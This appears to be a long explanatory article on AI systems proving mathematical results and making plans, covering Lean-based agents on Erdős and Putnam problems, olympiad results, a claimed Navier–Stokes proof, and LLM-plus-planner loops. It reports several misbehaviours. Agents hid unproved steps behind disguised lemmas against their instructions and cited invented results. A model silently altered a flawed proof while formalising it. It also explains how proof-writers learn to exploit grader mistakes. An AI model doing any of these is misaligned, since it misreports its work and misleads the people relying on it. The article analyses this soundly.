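Paul Erdős and his collaborators left more than a thousand open problems. In Problem 125, *A* is the set of sums of distinct powers of 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on), and *B* is the set of sums of distinct powers of 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question, open since 1996, is whether *A* + *B*, the set formed by adding each member of *A* to each member of *B*, has positive lower density. Lower density is the lowest level that a set's share of the numbers up to *N* keeps returning to as *N* grows.

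In simplified form, the Lean file says:

```
theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(default) ↔ 0 < lowerDensity (A + B) := by
  sorry
```

The agent must replace `default` with `True` or `False` and prove that its choice is right. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues show, the full agent reasoned for five minutes, chose `False` and broke the proof into four steps. AlphaProof proved three of them but failed on the last, which contained the main difficulty. The model judged this step too large and split off two smaller claims: that some power of 3 lies very close to some power of 4, and that the sums leave gaps at that scale. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

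The powers 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256 illustrate the idea behind the proof. Every member of *A* is 243 times a smaller member of *A*, plus at most 121. Every member of *B* is 256 times a smaller member of *B*, plus at most 85. Because 243 and 256 are close, a sum of the two is roughly 243 times a smaller member of *A* + *B*, plus at most 206. About 15% of each stretch of 243 numbers therefore contains no such sums. Larger powers that are proportionally closer together repeat the effect at larger scales, and each repetition cuts the share of numbers that are sums again, by at least 1% in the published proof. The share eventually falls below any positive level, so the lower density is zero. The proof does not rule out the share rising again between these scales.

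### Nine solved problems and 344 failures

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős statements then in Formal Conjectures, an open-source collection of problems in Lean. It solved nine (2.5%), for a few hundred dollars of computation each. The nine come from seven numbered problems, two of which contributed two parts each, and two are variants of the main question. Two parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years, although others later noted that a small change to a construction in the original paper would also have answered them.

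The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini had selected these from 2,649 conjectures, partly because they looked suitable for automatic proof, so the 9% success rate is weak evidence of how the agent would do on conjectures in general.

The failed attempts followed two patterns. Often the agent moved the whole difficulty into a single lemma that restated the theorem slightly differently, then left a `sorry` there, even when its instructions forbade this. In other cases it left a `sorry` on a lemma it described as an established result, but people who looked for the result found that the model had invented it. A reader could miss either flaw in a proof written in words, but in Lean the remaining `sorry` shows that the proof is unfinished.

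### How much the extra machinery contributed

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran all four agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent solved all nine, given 100 independent attempts at each. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the rest. Adding only AlphaProof to the basic agent clearly lowered the cost on two of the six problems in the main comparison and made little difference on the other four. These costs leave out AlphaProof's own computation, about $60 per problem, but including it did not change the overall findings.

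The choice of language model made a much larger difference. The basic agent solved none of the nine with Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and giving Flash access to AlphaProof did not help. AlphaProof on its own also solved none, using about 64 TPU-hours (under three TPU-days) per problem. It used 50 to 500 TPU-days when it trained on individual competition problems, so this result is only weak evidence of how its strongest mode would perform.

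The comparison has a serious weakness, because it covers only problems that the full agent had already solved and so can't show whether the basic agent could have solved any of the other 344. The basic agent also got 100 attempts at problems that were known to be solvable, whereas a real search would spread its budget over hundreds of problems that mostly are not. The experiment shows that these nine proofs did not need AlphaProof or evolutionary search, but not which agent would find more proofs for the same money across the whole collection.

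Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the full agent because, when they planned the project, simple loops did poorly on competition problems. They credit the basic agent's success to better language models and Lean's feedback, and they expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink. This supports the absorption view for AlphaProof and the evolutionary search, since a stronger general model made both largely unnecessary. It is not evidence that the model could have succeeded without Lean, because all four agents used it.

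### The Putnam problems of 2025

Other groups tested similar designs on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, where the median contestant scored 2 points out of 120. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives Lean tools to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The agent can search Lean's library, ask other language models for advice, and call an "informal prover", in which Gemini 3 Pro writes a proof in ordinary language, then checks and revises it for up to 20 rounds.

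*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro with more structured software. LEAP first tries to prove a theorem directly, using Lean's error messages to revise the proof. If that fails, it breaks the theorem into lemmas and tries to prove each one the same way. LEAP keeps every lemma in a shared record, so a result proved in one approach is available to all the others.

The table combines the results that the two papers report.

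| System | Type of model | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 single attempts per problem | general | 0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 128 single attempts per problem | trained for Lean | 0 |
| Hilbert | general, with Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4 |
| Aristotle | includes specialised provers | 9 or 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | trained for Lean | 11 |
| AxiomProver | several agents | 12 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | general | 12 |
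| LEAP | general | 12 |

Aristotle solved nine problems in a test by Kung and colleagues and ten in the results that Liu and colleagues cite. Liu and colleagues' own system achieved a perfect score, on a budget of about $50 for most problems but about $1,000 for Problem A5, which took it 34 hours.

### The model, the checker and the software

Kung and colleagues used Lean-IMO-Bench, their own set of 60 olympiad-style problems, to separate some of these influences. The table gives the percentage solved in the easier and harder halves.

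| System | Easier half | Harder half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 128 single attempts | 20.0 | 3.3 |
| Numina's software with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.3 | 23.3 |
| Numina's software with Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini as adviser | 76.7 | 43.3 |
| LEAP without the shared record of lemmas | 73.3 | 40.0 |
| LEAP | 83.3 | 56.7 |

Changing only the main model raised Numina's score by 33 points on the easier half. When both systems ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, LEAP scored 40 points more than Numina. However, Kung and colleagues had to adapt Numina's software to run on Gemini, and they wrote both LEAP and the benchmark. LEAP's five failures on the easier half were all geometry problems, a subject in which Lean's library had already limited AlphaProof.

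Lean's error messages alone greatly improved Gemini's results. On the easier half, Gemini solved 36.6% of the problems in one attempt with up to 20 rounds of corrections, compared with 20% in 128 attempts without feedback. Goedel-Prover-V2, the specialised model, scored 6.6% with corrections and 10% without. Using the checker's feedback is therefore a separate skill, which Gemini had and Goedel-Prover-V2 lacked.

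Lean's errors do not show whether a plan is good, so LEAP has a language model review each proposed set of lemmas before working on it. In a test on a single problem, Problem A5, the system succeeded within two runs with this reviewer and failed in eight runs without it. In one failed run, it kept proposing a lemma identical to the theorem it was trying to prove, much as AlphaProof Nexus did. Lean accepted every step because the theorem does follow from itself.

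Working out proofs in ordinary language also helped Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved four Putnam problems without its informal prover and 11 with it. The last one, A5, needed a separate copy of the agent to work on the key lemma alone, because the model lost track of its goal in long conversations. But a correct proof in words barely helped Gemini when it had to write the Lean proof in a single attempt, probably because a single attempt usually fails on the Lean code, and the quality of the mathematical idea decides the result only after the code has been corrected.

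LEAP also solved all nine Erdős problems from AlphaProof Nexus, without using AlphaProof, web search or the earlier proofs. This strengthens the case that a general model is enough for those nine, but the test used the same selection of problems.

Later systems concentrate on translating existing research proofs into Lean. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports formalising seven theorems from two papers, with 258 lemmas and theorems in total, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. In *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on 771 theorems and proofs that had no Lean version online. Within four attempts, Claude Code correctly translated 41.9% of them on its own, 72.5% with Numina's tools and 79.8% with AIProver. The corresponding figures for OpenAI's Codex were 34.1%, 44.5% and 62.4%. Good software thus still helps strong agents a lot, but it does not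 account for the whole gain, because both additions also bring in other language models.

### Whether the statement means what its author meant

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches the original question. A mismatch can easily arise with a word like "density", which has several mathematical definitions. For example, numbers with an odd number of digits make up 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only 9% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. The set has a lower density of 1/11 and an upper density of 10/11, but no "natural density", which exists only if the share approaches a single value.

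Part of Erdős problem 741 asks whether a set whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts whose own pairwise sums both have positive density. The first Lean version used natural density, and AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer was no. Thomas Bloom, who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, pointed out that Erdős probably meant upper density. With that change, AlphaProof Nexus proved that the answer was yes. Problem 125 needed a similar correction, from natural to lower density.

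Something similar happened with a problem posed by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent solved a version about functions with real values, and Green then explained that he had meant complex values. Numerical work suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it was one.

Before attempting a conjecture about a number sequence, AlphaProof Nexus had to prove that the Lean definition gave the sequence's known first terms. This check automatically catches a wrong definition, but not a mistranslated conjecture about a correctly defined sequence, so people still reviewed the results. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* lists validating solutions among the tasks of Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to use the system.

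Automatically translating statements into Lean is much less reliable than automatically checking proofs. Jana and colleagues cite the ShadowBench benchmark, on which the best agent's Lean versions of research-level statements compiled 61.8% of the time but matched the original meaning only 11.2% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that their agent sometimes noticed that a statement was false and rewrote it. They count this as a strength, and it is one when people work alongside the agent, but it could mislead anyone who assumes that the final theorem is the one they asked for.

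Lean still reduces the amount that people need to check. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* that once Lean accepts a proof, a reader needs to check only the main statement and the definitions it uses. Their system settled a 2014 question in commutative algebra with a proof that Lean accepted. For one theorem that LeanMarathon formalised, checking only these parts spares a reader most of 8,513 lines of code. The statement may need expert attention even in the largest projects. According to Jana and colleagues, Claude formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, but mathematicians supplied the formal statements it had to prove.

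A formal proof can also cover less than the result people quote. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a solution to Erdős problem 539. Codex, running GPT-5.5, formalised the main parts of the solution in Lean, and people checked that the Lean statements had the right meaning. However, the sharpest bound is proved only in ordinary language.

*From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. AlphaProof Nexus produced a valid proof for Erdős problem 846, but an internal OpenAI model had found the result independently. According to a discussion on the catalogue's website, the result also follows from an argument by Reiher, Rödl and Sales.

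## Olympiad and research proofs written in natural language

In AlphaProof Nexus, a general model supplies the mathematical ideas, but Lean's error messages guide every attempt. Other general models write proofs in ordinary language and get no such feedback while they work. Their results are a hard test for the tool version of the hybrid thesis, because exact checkers work better in mathematics than almost anywhere else.

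### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 a year earlier, the new models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access.

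The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they use for students. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs, and they had to agree on every score. Some other entrants submitted Lean proofs, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports.

According to a company statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google DeepMind's model got extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about olympiad problems. Students get far more preparation than that. Some models on sale that month did poorly on the contest, including xAI's Grok 4, which scored 11.9%, or about 5 points.

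OpenAI's model gave no answer to the sixth problem. In an interview with Scientific American, team members Alex Wei and Sheryl Hsu presented this as progress against hallucination, since earlier models tended to make up a proof when they could not solve a problem.

### Rewarding proofs without a formal checker

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, which is easy to compute when a problem has a short answer. The model writes a chain of thought that ends in, say, 408, and a program compares this with the known answer. The program checks only the final answer, but it is still a symbolic verifier, and it has to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Exact checking is therefore part of training even for models that never use Lean.

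However, a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. The answer to Problem 6 of the 2024 olympiad was 2, so a model that guessed small whole numbers would often get the full reward. Many research questions require a proof, so they have no short answer.

Developers can train a language model to grade natural-language proofs by having it learn to reproduce the marks people gave to a sample. Its marks then become the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model will learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, much as AlphaEvolve found loopholes in its scoring programs. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are correct proofs, another 5% hide a gap behind the word "clearly", and the grader passes both. At first, two-thirds of the rewards go to correct proofs. But on problems the model cannot solve, every reward goes to a flawed proof, so training on harder problems teaches the model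 to write flawed proofs that pass. Developers can have people mark the new flawed proofs and retrain the grader, which takes experts' time, or give the grader a reference solution, which exists only for solved problems.

Neither company has published how it graded proofs during training. The OpenAI team told Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenAI, in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that it had favoured general-purpose reinforcement learning for tasks that are hard to verify over tools built for mathematics. Google DeepMind said its training used more theorem-proving data, which could include Lean proofs. The olympiad results count against the tool version for contest problems, but they don't show whether the models needed exact checkers during training.

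### The unit distance problem

Contest problems have known solutions that a good student can find in a few hours. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős, which was an open research problem. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. With neighboring points spaced 1 apart, nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a 3 × 3 grid gives 12.

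A finer grid does better. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, two points are at distance 1 when they differ by *a* steps in one direction and *b* in the other, with *a*² + *b*² = 25. The solutions include 5 and 0 as well as 3 and 4, so a point well inside the grid has 12 partners instead of four. Erdős chose the spacing so that the number of solutions keeps growing with *n*, which gives about

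*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs for some constant *C*. The extra exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number.

The number of solutions depends on how 25 factorises among the Gaussian integers, because *a*² + *b*² = (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*). These are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, and used known theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. It then mapped points from a higher-dimensional lattice to the plane. For infinitely many values of *n*, this gives at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, has since shown that δ can be 0.014. The factor *n*^0.014 reaches 10 only when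 *n* has 72 digits, but the construction eventually gives more pairs than Erdős's grid because δ doesn't shrink as *n* grows.

OpenAI says that the model was general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor scaffolded to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians, among them Sawin, Gowers and Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, checked the proof but could not check how the model had found it. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, they saw only an edited version of its train of thought. Huang's eight successful trials with GPT-5.5 Pro make it less likely that the model had undisclosed help, although repeating the result may be easier once people know that the conjecture is false.

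The experts disagreed about how much the result showed. Gowers wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought that the assembled experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one, but most had believed Erdős's conjecture. She also recognised similar ideas in the literature that the model had not credited. Jacob Tsimerman of Toronto attributed the model's advantage to its ability to follow unpromising routes for longer than people can. Advocates of symbolic search used to claim this advantage for their own methods.

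### Wrong proofs and the cost of finding them

A success like this is weak evidence of how often a model's proofs are right. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge with ten research questions they had already solved, and revealed their solutions only afterwards. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the company's attempts at all ten and concedes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

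Litt told *Scientific American*, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the competing models together solved "maybe eight" of the ten problems but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. Some of the wrong proofs cited a published theorem but overstated it. Others had the crucial mistake buried in the middle of a tedious calculation. Eight out of ten therefore counts the best attempts from all the models, after experts had picked them out, and a single unchecked proof was much more likely to be wrong than that score suggests.

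In another test, paid experts spent two days together at Harvard grading AI-written solutions, whereas journal review of a typical proof takes half a year or more. The graders accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws, a standard that left some answers borderline. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the overall result in its headline. Williams, one of the organisers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task".

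Longer proofs make the problem worse because errors accumulate. If each page had an independent 1% chance of a fatal error, a 165-page proof would have only a 19% chance of being sound. Authors can often repair errors, but somebody has to find them first. The longest AI proofs of 2026 were at least 165 pages, and OpenAI used Lean for these.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether solutions in three dimensions always stay smooth. Of the problem's four versions, A and B require a proof that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts. C and D require an example in which smoothness breaks down, and the example may include a smooth outside force.

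OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove statements C and D of the official problem. In the claimed breakdown, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit within a finite time while its total energy stays finite. Whether this can happen without an outside force remains open.

The growing speed occurs in a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote this half of the construction for human readers. Let λ be the width of the vortex's core, which shrinks to zero at the moment of breakdown. The speed there grows like λ^(−1−δ), where δ is now a positive number below 1/200, and the core's length is about λ^(1−δ). Energy is proportional to speed squared times volume:

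λ^(−2−2δ) × λ² × λ^(1−δ) = λ^(1−3δ).

This goes to zero along with λ. When the core is a thousandth as wide, the fluid in it moves about a thousand times as fast but carries only about a thousandth of the energy.

The vortex alone does not satisfy the equations, and only an unlimited outside force could balance the remainder it leaves. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* how small, rapidly oscillating pulses supply the missing push. A cosine wave averages zero over a full cycle, but its square averages one half. Because the flow of momentum depends on products of velocities, a pulse can push the fluid steadily even though its velocity averages zero. The vortex first amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, damps it. The pulses leave smaller errors, which repeated corrections reduce until the remainder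 is a smooth force.

### How the agents found it

OpenAI used many copies of an unreleased model as agents that could exchange messages, read a stored copy of the internet, and run code. Some groups tried to prove that solutions stay smooth, and others that they break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. People at OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

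The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours formalising the proof in Lean and verifying it. OpenAI says the agents already had the proof before they used Lean to check it, whereas AlphaProof Nexus used Lean during the search to reject faulty steps. This is evidence that strong models can find long proofs without a proof checker to correct them. They may still need other exact tools, because the agents could run code and OpenAI has not explained what they used it for.

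The role of outside work is also in dispute. OpenAI says it started work after hearing a rumour, which it later traced to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had found a breakdown for the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they got that result first. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of OpenAI products helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the episode raised doubts about whether researchers can safely use such products for unpublished work.

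### What the Lean proof confirmed

A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that OpenAI's Lean proof differs from its written one. An estimate in the written proof bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the closest Lean version needs five because it sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean proof establishes a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean proof doesn't show the written proof is correct, but not that the written proof is wrong.

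They illustrate the problem with a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but at *x* = 0 that product is −1 and the expression is 1. When a user asked GPT-6 Astra to write this proof in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who then trusted the original proof because "Lean had checked it" would have been misled.

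Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose, which faithful translation requires, is in general harder than deciding whether a program halts. This is a worst-case result, so it gives little indication of how often a good translator fails on an ordinary paper.

The theorem itself looks secure. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI has said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Lei and Ren support the written argument in two papers that run to more than 280 pages, compared with OpenAI's 165. They changed several steps, claimed no original mathematical contribution and called the work a major advance.

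*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) already uses OpenAI's solution to construct other solutions that break down and lie close to any given smooth solution. The paper takes OpenAI's solution as given, so it doesn't check whether that solution is correct.

OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Clay Institute would require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before awarding it, according to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours*.

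### 722 manuscripts and a million lines of Lean

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI released only the results it judged significant. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service, so most needed far less than the Navier–Stokes effort.

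International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claimed results. One is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another is that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros would have real part exactly 1/2.

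Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI has warned that the rest may contain errors. It consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, but the group has not endorsed the results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing used for each result. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but neither the prompts nor the model's name.

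Credit had already been an issue with ten results from Astra released in August. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the model generated the arguments, while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that some mathematicians objected to the release's academic standards. A proof can pass every check in Lean without crediting the people whose ideas it uses.

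By early November, mathematicians meeting at the Royal Society in London were complaining that AI companies had flooded the field with nearly impenetrable papers. By then, OpenAI had announced three more results. It released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems.

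OpenAI held back the written proof of the third, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium Prize problem is to determine whether the theory has rigorous foundations and whether it predicts a "mass gap", meaning that it has no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have solved only the first part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists spent about two weeks examining the claim after the announcement and said on 10 November that they were satisfied.

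The committee members checked that the Lean version stated the right problem and relied on Lean for the proof, which runs to about a million lines of code. The written proof is 1,147 pages long and had not been published when they gave their verdict. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" it.

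## Language models paired with planners, logic solvers and outside checkers

A program can check a plan much as Lean checks a proof, if someone has specified exactly what each action requires and changes.

### A planning problem with three blocks

Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on A. A robot hand can hold one block at a time. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A planner is a program that solves problems described by states, actions and a goal. A state is the list of facts true at one moment. In a problem where a hand moves blocks A, B and C, the first state might be that C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear (nothing is on top of them), and the hand is empty. Each action has conditions, which must hold beforehand, and effects, which change the list. The hand can lift C off A only if the hand is empty and C is clear. Afterwards the hand holds C, and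 A is clear. The goal is a list of facts that the last state must contain.

The order of the actions matters. If the robot clears A and puts it straight onto B, it achieves half the goal but can no longer lift B. The shortest plan has six actions: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

Three blocks can form only 13 arrangements, but ten can form about 59 million, so a planner needs to estimate which states are close to the goal. One common estimate assumes that a fact, once true, stays true, and adds up the actions needed for each part of the goal. Here, A on B needs three actions (lift C, pick up A, stack A) and B on C needs two, totaling five. The estimate misses the sixth action, putting C down, because it treats the hand as still empty after lifting C. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for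 LLMs*, found that this decades-old estimate closely ranked problems by the length of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93. A neural network they designed for the same job reached 0.40.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one. A verifier starts from the first state and checks that each action's conditions hold before applying it, then checks whether the final state meets the goal.

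### Translating the problem for a solver

Most planners read problems in a formal language called PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). A domain file defines the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) pairs OpenAI's GPT-4 with a planner called Fast Downward. GPT-4 turns an English description into a problem file, the planner uses that file and a domain file that a person had already written to find a plan, and GPT-4 puts the plan back into English. In its first file for a problem with five blocks, GPT-4 invented a fact called "empty" and left out that one block was on the table. After seeing one worked example, it wrote a file that the planner could solve.

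Without a worked example, LLM+P solved no tasks in any of the seven domains tested. With one, it solved 90% of the block-stacking tasks, while GPT-4 planning alone solved 30%. It also solved every task involving a robot barman mixing drinks, while GPT-4 alone solved none. Neither approach solved any of the floor-tile painting tasks.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) prompts a model to translate each logic puzzle for one of four kinds of solver. For example, "the blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes `blue_book > yellow_book`, where each name stands for a position from 1 to 5. If the solver cannot run the translation, the model receives the error message and tries again. Across five sets of questions, Logic-LM did 39.2% better on average than the model answering directly, and 18.4% better than the model using a chain of thought. In *SatLM* (2023), the model describes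 the problem in Python syntax, with the original sentences as comments, and a solver then works out the steps.

A solver gives an error message only when it cannot run the model's translation. If the model mistakenly writes `blue_book < yellow_book`, the solver returns a wrong arrangement and no error.

### Kambhampati's argument for an outside verifier

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, wants language models to do more than translate, but he does not trust their plans. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that a language model takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is, so it cannot be working out the answer. They say it instead retrieves something close to its training data. This provides useful general knowledge, such as what a wedding plan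 usually includes. But a plan only works if its actions don't interfere with each other, as they do when A is moved too early in the three-block problem. Kambhampati and colleagues say that many papers credited models with planning on tasks where such conflicts did not matter, or where people stepped in to fix them.

Kambhampati and colleagues see no reason to expect a language model to check plans better than it makes them. Checking a plan is usually easier than finding one, so a model might still be able to recognise a good plan, but they argue that a task's difficulty makes no difference to a system that retrieves its answers.

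The LLM-Modulo proposal is a version of the propose-and-check loop. The model proposes a plan, a set of verifiers tests it, and a controller turns the errors they find into the next prompt. In LLM+P's five-block example, GPT-4 on its own moved block b3 onto b5 in its second step and tried to put b2 onto b5 in its fourth. A verifier would report that b5 was not clear at step four.

A sound verifier never accepts an invalid plan, so any plan returned by a loop with sound verifiers is valid by the rules they apply. The loop may still fail to return a plan, depending on whether the model ever proposes a valid one.

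Kambhampati and colleagues prefer verifiers to planners for problems that are hard to state in a single formal language. One verifier can check the budget, another can check the dates, and a language model can judge style. They concede that an ordinary planner uses far less computation when it can handle the problem. They also suggest training models on plans that have passed the verifiers, which is close to the training version of the hybrid thesis.

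The argument from constant time per token is much weaker than it was. Kambhampati and colleagues set chains of thought aside because, they argued, these change the question put to the model. Reasoning models now write chains of thought by default, and write longer ones for harder problems.

### What the loop gained

In the group's early tests, feedback from VAL, a standard plan verifier, raised accuracy to 82% on block stacking within 15 rounds and to 70% on delivery problems. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) then tested this feedback loop on four scheduling tasks written in ordinary language, with up to ten rounds each. The table gives the percentage solved.

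| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with verifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with flights, meals and rooms | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a free slot in several calendars | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

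The verifiers were the benchmarks' own scoring programs, which gave the loop access to scoring criteria that the model alone lacked. Gundawar and colleagues partly address this advantage by showing that GPT-4 Turbo could write equally good verifiers with small corrections.

GPT-4o's ten attempts at each calendar problem were clearly not independent, because independent attempts would have solved nearly all the problems and GPT-4o solved 83.3%. Much of the possible improvement therefore lay in getting the model to propose different answers. When the researchers removed options that the verifiers had already rejected, GPT-4o's score on itineraries rose from 21% to 36%. Asking the smaller GPT-4o mini for several answers at a time raised its calendar score from 61.6% to 87.4%. Naming one error worked better than telling the model only that its answer was wrong, and about as well as listing every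 error.

Verifiers helped least when the model almost never produced a good candidate answer. On the 200 ten-city trips, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 8 right without a verifier and 15 with one.

### Models that check their own plans

Kambhampati's group also tested models as their own critics. One test was graph colouring, which means colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was bad at this and no better at judging finished colourings. Its answers got worse when it criticised and revised them, because it rejected some correct colourings and ended on wrong ones.

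*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) includes the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one model answered 6 / (1 / 4), which equals 24 but uses only one of the 1s. A few lines of code would catch the mistake.

Later work disputes the conclusion. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that better prompting alone beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) describes prompting a model to evaluate the conditions of each action in turn, and presents this as a way to improve plans without an outside verifier. The model then carries out a verifier's procedure in text, as the absorption view predicts. It can still make a mistake at any step, so its approval is weaker evidence that a plan is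 valid than VAL's.

### Renaming the blocks

A model may solve block-stacking problems because its training data included many of them. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) is a benchmark designed to separate planning from recall. Its main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the problems but changes the words, so "pick up" might become "attack". This does not affect a planner, which never uses the meaning of a name.

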